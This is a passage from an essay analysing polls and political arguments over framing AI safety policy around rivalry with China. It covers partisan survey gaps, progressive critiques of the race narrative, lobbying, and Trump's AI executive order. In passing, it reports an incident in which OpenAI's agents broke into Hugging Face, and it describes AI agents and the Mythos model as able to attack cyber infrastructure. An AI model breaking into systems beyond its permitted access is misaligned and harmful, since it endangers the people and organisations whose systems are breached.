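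This is too generous, because weighting makes a sample less precise. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 3.1 points, but the institute gives 4.2, about a third more. If weighting has the same effect within each party, the margin on the gap between them rises from 7 points to nearly 10. The 11-point gap on export controls exceeds even the larger figure. The 9-point gap on testing exceeds only the smaller one, and the 6-point gap on cybersecurity exceeds neither. The Democratic leads of five points on the off switch and on mandatory standards are within the margin too. (The party groups actually contained 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats, which changes little. None of these margins covers the possibility that people who join survey panels differ from people who don't.)

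The gap on testing is also doubtful because it nearly disappears when respondents are sorted by their 2024 vote. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 61% of Trump voters and 60% of Harris voters supported testing for national security risks.

In its summary, the institute calls export controls the widest partisan gap in the survey, but its topline results contain wider ones, with Democrats more supportive. The 12-point gap on safety review is awkward for advocates of a security frame. After a mention of the wish to stay ahead of foreign competitors, respondents chose between a safety review, described as a check for cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and helping American companies move fast. Most Republicans chose the review, but they were less likely to than Democrats.

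Republicans are also no more supportive than Democrats of keeping powerful AI from America's enemies. They trail by three points, which is not a significant difference. The goal is hawkish, but the question names no country and no policy for achieving it. The institute found a similar tie in 2024, when, according to Time, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach, which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, to moving as fast as possible. The partisan gap evidently depends on the policy proposed and the wording of the question, as well as on whether the subject is security.

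A second poll by the institute, of 1,023 likely voters on June 18, shows how much the gap can vary even among chip measures. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) covers three bills in Congress:

- The MATCH Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China, had the support of 77% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats.
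- The Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to report signs that chips are going to banned countries or users, had the support of 68% and 57%.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of exports to "countries of concern", had the support of 72% and 63%.

Only the MATCH Act question named China, and it had the widest gap of the three questions, at 18 points. It also had the highest Republican support, while Democratic support fell between its levels on the other two. This is roughly what we would expect under the gain claim if naming China attracts Republicans without repelling Democrats. But the MATCH Act also calls for allies to follow rules that American companies already follow, which might appeal to Republicans as fair. The poll can't separate the two explanations because nobody saw a version of the question that didn't mention China.

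In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), institute director Daniel Colson concludes more broadly that voters put security first when it competes with commercial innovation. In the poll, 69% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats did so, which is hardly evidence that the security argument appeals specifically to conservatives.

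### Republican support for security measures and for plain safety measures

An advocate deciding how to address Republicans needs to know whether more of them will support a measure if it is about security. Answering that requires comparing Republican support for security measures with Republican support for plain safety measures, rather than comparing Republicans with Democrats. In the June survey, Republicans supported security measures no more than plain safety measures.

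Between 65% and 72% of Republicans supported the three security measures. More supported an off switch (83%) and mandatory standards (77%), but those questions were easier to agree with. The fairest comparison is among the three questions about checking models before release, which all gave an argument on each side. Republican support was 65% for national security testing, 66% for a formal safety review and 72% for mandatory safety tests. When forced to choose, 64% of Republicans preferred a review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed" to lighter oversight, even though drugs are among the most heavily regulated products in the country.

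Republicans' lead on national security testing therefore exists because fewer Democrats supported it. Democratic support was 56%, eight points lower than for a formal safety review and 16 points lower than for mandatory safety tests. Distrust of Trump's government can't easily explain the eight-point gap, since the question about the review also attributed the idea to White House officials. Some Democrats may object to the security label itself. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

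On these figures, the security frame does not raise support among Republicans and may lower it among Democrats. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the questions differ in other ways. For example, the question on mandatory safety tests also used security language, since it included the argument that the tests would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology. These comparisons are also not experiments. The institute says it ran split-sample experiments on wording, in which different groups see different versions of a question, but its crosstabs show that virtually all 1,007 respondents answered each of the questions on testing and review.

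The most likely reason the security frame has no advantage is that Republican voters don't much share the objection it is meant to avoid. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored five proposals to regulate AI. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, says that Republican voters mostly don't accept that leaving AI unregulated would be best.

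Polls of Republicans alone can make the security frame look more powerful than it is. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported government testing for national security risks before release, 12 points more than the AI Policy Institute found for a similar proposal a month later. But ARI told respondents that Trump was considering the plan and gave no argument against it, while the institute didn't mention Trump and included the critics' case. Trump's name may well have raised Republican support more than the word "security" did.

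Raising China could also backfire with Republicans. America's New Majority Project found in 2024 that 66% of Republicans preferred policies limiting rapid AI development. It also found that the prospect of China becoming the world leader could soften public support for such limits. In the table, only the AI Policy Institute's question on shared international standards gave the China argument for speed as a reason to oppose a safety measure. Republican support for those standards was 49%, the lowest for any item, though Republicans' general reluctance to coordinate AI rules with other countries probably contributed.

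### What American Compass's China hawks want

American Compass, which wants to ban the sale of advanced AI chips to China, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. After reading arguments for and against, 67% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats favored banning the sale of any AI chips to China (American Compass, 2026). Most of the others would sell only older chips, while 12% of Democrats and about 4% of Republicans would sell the most advanced ones. The partisan gap is 17 points on a total ban but about 8 on keeping the most advanced chips from China.

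The survey also asked people who wanted restrictions which argument for restrictions was most compelling. Among supporters of a total ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Only 17% chose the argument that the United States is in a race with China and should build the largest possible lead. Supporters of a partial ban were more divided, with 26% choosing danger and 18% the race. American Compass did not publish these answers by party, and people can be wrong about what persuades them. Still, the answers are a reason to use a version of the China argument that begins with the danger of the technology, which is much closer to what safety advocates believe than talk of winning is.

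In a survey taken shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing, 39% of respondents were China hawks, which American Compass defines as people who call China a rival or an adversary and oppose both Chinese investment in the United States and chip exports to China. When asked whether Trump should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation or take a hard line that would further separate the two economies, even the hawks preferred cooperation, by 55% to 24%.

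Some of them may simply have wanted Trump's trip to succeed. But the result fits the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' finding that many Republicans favored both trade restrictions and a trade deal. People can want to keep a technology from China without wanting a general confrontation, so an advocate who asks for chip controls gains little by also calling for a new cold war.

It also means hawkish voters need not oppose an AI agreement with China. In ARI's May survey, 77% of Republicans supported having Trump negotiate one on matters such as keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, and 9% opposed it. The question was leading, since it described Trump forcing China to accept American rules. But Beall had in mind an agreement presented as American strength, and Republican voters seem willing to consider one.

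### Republican leaders and binding rules

If most Republican voters already favor testing, the China argument is needed more in Congress than among the public. A Republican legislator who might support testing needs a reason that colleagues and the White House will accept, and defense against China could be one. AE Studio's meetings are evidence for this narrower claim, and the voter surveys do not contradict it.

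Republican legislators can also make a security case without China. In a letter that Solender obtained, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their testing bill because swarms of AI agents had shown that they could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". ARI and a coalition that included the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies and the progressive group Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that national security is at stake, and their letter never mentions China (ARI, 2026). Evidence that a security argument works therefore does not necessarily show that the China argument works.

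So far, most Republicans who accept the security argument have not backed binding rules, though Hawley has. Mahmood's national security strategy would have agencies test advanced models but does not propose requiring companies to submit them. On September 15, 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the America First Policy Institute said it favored addressing legitimate national security risks "through existing authorities", meaning without a new law. The same day, Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies "can self-police", as Roll Call reported.

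Even concern about an American model can lead to support for controls on China alone. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, had underscored the risks of advanced AI. But he devoted his remarks to competition with China and the importance of export controls. Those controls would not require anyone to test Mythos, though they might keep China from building a similar model.

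## The progressive case that the argument serves technology and defense firms

Republican legislators who cite China mostly propose controls on China, not on American companies. Some progressive critics think the argument usually has this result. They hold that technology companies and the defense establishment promote the rivalry with China because they profit from it, and that safety advocates who invoke China help them.

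### What the critics claim

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, made an early version of this critique in *US-China AI Race* (2023). It argues that industry and national security figures use talk of an AI race to fend off regulation and attract state support. *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of the institute's report *Artificial Power*, called the race "a critical asset for US AI firms". A company that officials see as vital to national defense can present any rule that slows it down as harmful to the country. It can ask for public support on the same grounds, and the government may feel unable to let it fail.

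Companies don't have to lobby for this view if legislators already hold it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes testimony that expressed "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests.

In *The rivalry peril*, international relations scholar Van Jackson and historian Michael Brenes (2025) argue more broadly about foreign policy that prolonged competition with China worsens inequality, leads to xenophobia and weakens democracy. According to a summary of their Sinica Podcast interview, they see the rivalry as a domestic political project that moves public money from social welfare to defense. They call this "national security Keynesianism", after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who favored public spending to revive a weak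 economy. They consider defense spending a poor way to create jobs. They also argue that rivalry makes dissent suspect, so people who question the spending can look disloyal.

The AI Now Institute's account centers on industry, whereas Jackson and Brenes put more of the blame on officials and foreign policy experts. According to the Quincy Institute's *Book Talk*, they argue that the foreign policy establishment embraced competition with China to restore its own legitimacy after wars and financial turmoil had discredited it. A sympathetic review in Responsible Statecraft says they also attack the myth that the Cold War left the United States stronger and more united, which hawks use to promote the rivalry. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) likewise finds that the "cold war" framing of AI comes largely from state actors and policy pundits, who regard AI's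 military uses as key to national security.

It matters who is right about this. If companies invented the rivalry, then exposing their financial interest would do a lot to discredit the China argument. If officials believed in it for their own reasons, companies have mostly taken advantage of a belief that would exist without them. (How many ordinary Democrats share either view is a separate question.)

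### How the race story changed between 2017 and 2026

Transformer's history of the narrative of an AI race with China draws on the paper *When the Chips Are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. The history begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles took notice at once. In a sponsored magazine article, the defense contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank called the contest at least as consequential as the space race.

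Companies and officials then used the story for different purposes. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, cited Chinese competition when he testified to the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of user data. The following year, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced broad chip controls in October 2022.

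Trump kept the China argument but revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks said the release proved Trump right, because Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

At least one person has profited directly from the China argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 that called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China. Shortly afterward he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may well believe what he wrote, and investing based on one's beliefs is not dishonest, but he now also has a financial reason to want the government to agree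 with him.

Transformer doubts that the race exists in the form Americans describe. China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state effort to build such a system would probably require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that goes further, saying that the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States.

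If that is right, American warnings that China is racing to build general intelligence are threat inflation, meaning they present the danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. However, several Chinese chief executives, including DeepSeek's, have said they want to build such systems. China could also use advanced chips for weapons, surveillance or hacking without trying to build general intelligence. The evidence therefore weakens the case for racing to build general intelligence first more than the case for keeping chips from the Chinese military.

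### Relief from antitrust law and regulation

The best-documented early uses of the argument concern antitrust. In April 2018 a news photographer photographed Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". His deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, made a similar point publicly in 2019.

In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, extended the argument to antitrust legislation. It published a paper arguing that several House bills would endanger national security, partly because limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former national security officials then sent a similarly worded letter. According to the AI Now Institute, a later Politico investigation found that all twelve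 had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

Congress did not pass the bills. It's unclear how much the China argument contributed, since the industry opposed them on many other grounds. The argument failed elsewhere. In July 2021 Biden declared in an order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, rather than "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The Trump administration continued antitrust cases against Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company. China was also tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which makes it odd to claim that the United States must spare its companies to keep up.

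Opponents of privacy rules made much the same case. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive during "a global race with China". The AI Now Institute replies that China has a growing body of data protection law and that Chinese companies aren't free to do as they like with personal data. It does not claim that the Chinese government enforces this law well.

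The case closest to AI safety is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the China argument was one of several that opponents had used. Eight Democratic members of Congress, for example, had written to Newsom against the bill and summed up their concern as its effect on "the innovation economy of California".

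They have since put more money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favor the industry's agenda and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

### The executive order that Trump postponed

In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of his executive order on AI testing and said publicly that he was protecting the American lead over China (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, Associated Press).

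The order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. In April the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model.

Other reports give different explanations for the postponement. According to Semafor's sources, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI adviser in March, persuaded the White House to call off the signing. Musk denied this, writing on X that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several of the chief executives due at the ceremony couldn't come.

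These explanations could all be partly true. But if Axios's anonymous source is right, Trump publicly cited China as the reason for a decision he had made on other grounds. This is roughly what the critics say happens, though the source is describing another person's motives. It would also mean that the China argument had little effect on this decision, since Trump would have objected to the order anyway.

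The opponents of the order gained only a delay of less than two weeks and a shorter review, in a program that companies could have declined to join. Even the original version would not have required companies to obtain a license, according to Semafor. The order that Trump signed in early June still provides for reviews of up to 30 days, Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, quotes a CNBC reporter who called the signed order "slightly weaker" than expected.

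The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, had both indicated that they favored the voluntary reviews, according to Fortune (2026). The China argument helped the companies that opposed the order but worked against what these two had said they wanted.

The government continued to rely on voluntary measures. Over the summer, officials circulated a draft order for an organization through which developers of the most advanced models would regulate themselves. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that this effort also stalled. In October, Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also turned down proposals for the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, despite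 progress at his summit with Xi.

### Public money and infrastructure

As early as 2017, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer. There is no indication that OpenAI received the money.

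In 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI used the rivalry with China to argue for faster data center construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for AI training material. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the company's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and counts Anthropic among the companies that adopted national security language in their submissions.

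The finished plan called for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up infrastructure projects, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially for the military. OpenAI had asked for some of this, but its submission may have changed very little, because the administration already wanted to deregulate and several of Trump's advisers came from technology investing.

Most of the public help that the AI Now Institute describes comes in forms other than cash, such as access to federal land and favorable energy policy. In 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites where companies could build data centers quickly, and Trump signed an order to expand coal mining that cited the power demand from data centers. The largest sum in the institute's account is $500 billion in private money for Stargate, a data center venture involving OpenAI. The institute worries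 that the public will eventually pay through taxes or higher electricity bills if the government comes to treat the industry as too important to fail. The companies' gains so far don't prove that such a bailout will happen.

The institute cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The program failed by its own standards. The episode suggests that fear of a foreign rival can lead a government to spend badly, but it doesn't show that companies caused the fear.

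Public programs meant to reduce large companies' power can also benefit those companies. Schmidt's commission warned that the concentration of AI in a few companies threatened American competitiveness. One proposal that cited its work, the National AI Research Resource, would give researchers around the country access to computing power. But the government owned too little computing power to supply them, and the AI Now Institute expected that the government would have to rent it from the same few companies.

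### Military contracts

The money at stake is clearer for defense firms. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Both companies pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer.

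The Pentagon's budget request may differ from what Congress provides. "Up to $10 billion" is a ceiling, and the government can spend much less. The request has grown to a little over twice its 2021 level, well short of the fivefold rise in spending that Schmidt's commission recommended. Palantir was also selling software to the military and intelligence agencies long before anyone in Washington talked about an AI race.

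The critics' case is strongest against the companies that told Congress China was outspending the United States, asked it to increase a department's budget, and then received contracts from that department. It is unclear how much of the money they would have won without the warnings, but they had an obvious interest in making China's effort seem large.

Other companies have since moved toward military work. OpenAI changed its rules to permit military use of its models, and Meta offered its models to the government for national security purposes in November 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a ban on using its AI for weapons, which it had adopted after employee protests in 2018. The AI Now Institute connects these changes to the government increasingly treating AI as a security matter. Jackson and Brenes object to the shift of public money from welfare to defense, and that objection would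 apply to the contracts even if each one bought something useful.

### Why critics think the case for restriction helps the case for speed

Both versions of the China argument start from the premise that the United States must stay ahead. Critics therefore think that an advocate who persuades people to support keeping chips from China also gives them a reason to want American companies to build AI as fast as possible, and to distrust anyone who would slow those companies down.

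The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence have strengthened the AI industry by drawing attention to its products. In its view, the people who give these warnings portray flawed systems as all-powerful, which feeds the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. It says this reasoning has already led to increasingly aggressive export controls.

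Transformer's history gives the charge some support. It reports that the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for such controls on Anthropic's behalf. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on catastrophic risks, funded two research organizations whose ideas influenced the administration. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes partly from within AI safety. When Trump took office, his advisers continued the race with China but dropped the safety requirements.

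Amodei is an even better example. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to do the same. Two years later he asked the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea by citing the American lead over China, which Amodei had urged the country to build. Amodei could fairly reply that he wanted the lead to gain time for safety, but a president who values the lead for its own sake has no reason to use it that way.

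However, the argument for speed did not depend on safety advocates. Zuckerberg was using it against regulation in 2018, years before most officials had heard of existential risk from AI, and Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz have their own reasons to use it now. Safety advocates who cite China may make it somewhat more respectable, especially among people who worry about safety, but nobody has measured by how much. Others would probably keep using the argument even if every safety advocate stopped.

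Critics also worry about the effect on China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even if China isn't racing toward superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to once people come to believe in a race. A little evidence of harm already exists. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the conference that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

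Something similar happens to people in the United States who propose cooperation. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for joint work on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that legislators who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Advocates who describe China as an enemy make such accusations easier to believe. Critics could just as easily make them against a plan like Amodei's, which depends on an eventual agreement with Beijing.

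### Companies that lose from restriction

Technology companies have opposed some of the policies that the China argument leads to, which suggests that the argument does not simply serve their industry. Chip controls have cost American companies a lot of money. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory when the government began to require licenses for sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has lobbied against tightening them. In August 2026 Nvidia and other companies also objected when the White House considered banning Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

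The AI Now Institute partly concedes the point, calling the newer version of the arms race "a double-edged sword" for companies like Nvidia and Oracle. Phenomenal World (2025) still puts industry interests at the center, arguing that American technology leaders had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls, so they and the Trump administration turned to exporting American chips and models around the world.

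Companies tend to favor the version of the China argument that suits their business. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so chip export controls hold back some of its rivals without reducing its sales. This pattern supports the modest criticism that companies use the rivalry with China selectively, but it counts against the idea that the industry has a single agenda, because advocating export controls helps some large companies and hurts others, including Nvidia.

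The September 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown is harder for the critics to explain. According to Garekar, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supported it, while Trump and his allies dismissed their warnings as overblown or self-serving. Trump used China as a reason to refuse the restraint that the industry's leaders were asking for. A progressive might still agree with Trump's allies about the leaders' motives, since large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. There is also reason to doubt their commitment. The AI Now Institute points out that Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", and that OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

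Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company's interests can also conflict with the military's. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. The majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional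 retaliation for the company's speech.

Anthropic's dispute with the government was about the conditions on which the military could use its models. A company that cared only about military revenue would presumably have accepted the government's terms, so the dispute is good evidence about Anthropic's priorities. It is weaker evidence about whether the industry as a whole gains from rivalry with China, because Anthropic had not objected to military work as such and other companies can take on work that it loses.

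### Whether profit discredits the argument

An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain. Transformer itself concedes that some people who tell the race story sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns. Whether Chinese access to advanced chips endangers the United States depends on what China would do with them, not on how much Nvidia or Anthropic earns.

A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it, particularly when the company is the only source. Altman's story of a Chinese Manhattan Project did not convince anyone who could test it. Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges through which Chinese companies copied its models is more specific, but Anthropic competes with those companies. A legislator would be wise to ask for the evidence behind either claim before acting on it.

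This reply doesn't answer the whole critique. The AI Now Institute and Jackson and Brenes also argue that talk of rivalry shifts money and power to companies and the military, which it could do even if every statement about China were true. To answer that, a safety advocate has to look at whom a particular proposal would burden. Chip controls alone require nothing of American developers. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill would burden those developers, so an advocate who cites China in support of it is not helping the companies much.

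## The case for leaving China out of safety messages

Safety advocates who don't want to promote rivalry with China can leave China out of their messages. Two claims support doing so even for advocates who don't object to the rivalry. One is that most Republicans and most Democrats already want the government to regulate AI, so a safety message can win a majority without mentioning China. The other is that mentioning China reminds voters of the main argument against regulation and encourages them to weigh safety against winning the AI race.

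Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, though their size depends on the question. In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Specific measures get more support, and the parties are closer together on them. According to *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. The program also surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and Republican support for the agency was at least 66% in all of them. It chose questions on which both parties had agreed before, so the results show where the parties agree but not how often.

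Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects dozens of such results and warns legislators that siding with the AI industry puts them at odds with public opinion. It mentions competition with China only to say that Americans overwhelmingly reject it as a reason to leave AI unregulated. The 2024 poll behind that claim supports it less clearly than the memo suggests.

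### What persuaded conservatives in Engagious's dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which lines they like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests in July and August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious concluded that one story about AI worked with all four groups.

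The script begins with problems that people already notice, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moves on to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Next come future dangers, starting with people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and ending with AI that threatens people by itself. The policies come last: testing by the Department of Energy, incident reports, a kill switch, stronger export controls on AI chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers. China plays no part in the script's explanation of why AI is dangerous, although the export controls are aimed largely at China.

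The first version of the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and says this account had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

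Engagious doesn't explain why the warnings failed with conservatives. Distrust of the industry may have contributed, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That share must include many liberals, yet the warnings persuaded the liberals in the dial tests. Conservatives may also have suspected that the warnings were self-serving, as Trump's allies said in September.

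The Hugging Face story doesn't require anyone to trust a chief executive. It also gives conservatives a reason other than China to test American models, since the agents belonged to an American company.

Conservatives in the groups accepted regulation reluctantly, and they preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Mahmood and others would get around this reluctance by presenting tests as national defense. Engagious's result suggests that advocates can do this more simply by describing the tests without using the word "regulation". In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe, so an advocate who wants only those policies may not need to convince people to worry about one.

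These focus groups can show how people reason about a message, but not how many voters would react the same way, and Engagious gives no percentages. The second script also differed from the first in other ways that may explain some of the improvement. It acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Part of the break-in's effect came from participants not having heard of it before, and more voters will know about it as time passes.

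China came up in the groups anyway. Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get hold of chips and use them against the United States. Some of the conservative men objected that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those who objected supported a binding international agreement.

That may have been only a handful of men, and national polls are mixed. The Program for Public Consultation found that 78% of Republicans favored an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, while Fox News found that six in ten preferred the United States to act independently on AI rules. Only the Fox poll offered independent action as an alternative. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 82% of Republicans said they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit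 AI. That distrust could explain why the men wanted a binding agreement, but it also means that advocates who propose one will have to explain how anyone would catch China cheating.

### Ten arguments about testing, none of them about China

The University of Maryland's 2025 survey covered far more people than the dial tests and presented both sides. Its 1,202 respondents considered a proposal to require new AI programs to pass a test run by the government or an approved third party before anyone could use them for important decisions. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, rated each, and then gave their own view. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material for accuracy and balance.

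The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the ratings by party. On average, the arguments for testing convinced 83% of both Republicans and Democrats, while the arguments against it convinced 68% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats. In the end, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favored the proposal. Republicans were more receptive to the objections than Democrats, but no more likely to oppose the tests. People can find an objection convincing and still decide that other considerations outweigh it.

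Accounts of actual harm did better than principles. One argument described how a program that state governments used to detect unemployment insurance fraud wrongly accused thousands of people, and 48% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats found it very convincing. An argument about the government's duty to prevent harm was very convincing to 41% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. This fits Engagious's experience with the Hugging Face story.

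None of the ten arguments mentions China, so a large majority of Republicans can evidently come to support testing without hearing about it. But the objections in the survey concerned only innovation, costs, bureaucratic bias and the ability of companies to regulate themselves. The survey left out the objection that regulation is an obstacle to American dominance, which the White House had just raised in its AI Action Plan. The tests also covered programs that decide matters such as loans, jobs and health insurance. A Republican who wants the government to check those programs for bias and errors might feel differently about delaying a powerful new model.

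The survey came closer to the China argument in a question about a treaty banning weapons that can fire without a human decision. One argument against the treaty was that countries that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage, so "we should not tie our arm behind our back". No country was named in it. The argument convinced 65% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats, yet 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favored the treaty. It also included the claim that such weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so it isn't clear how much of its appeal came from fear of rivals.

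### Jobs and the cost of living

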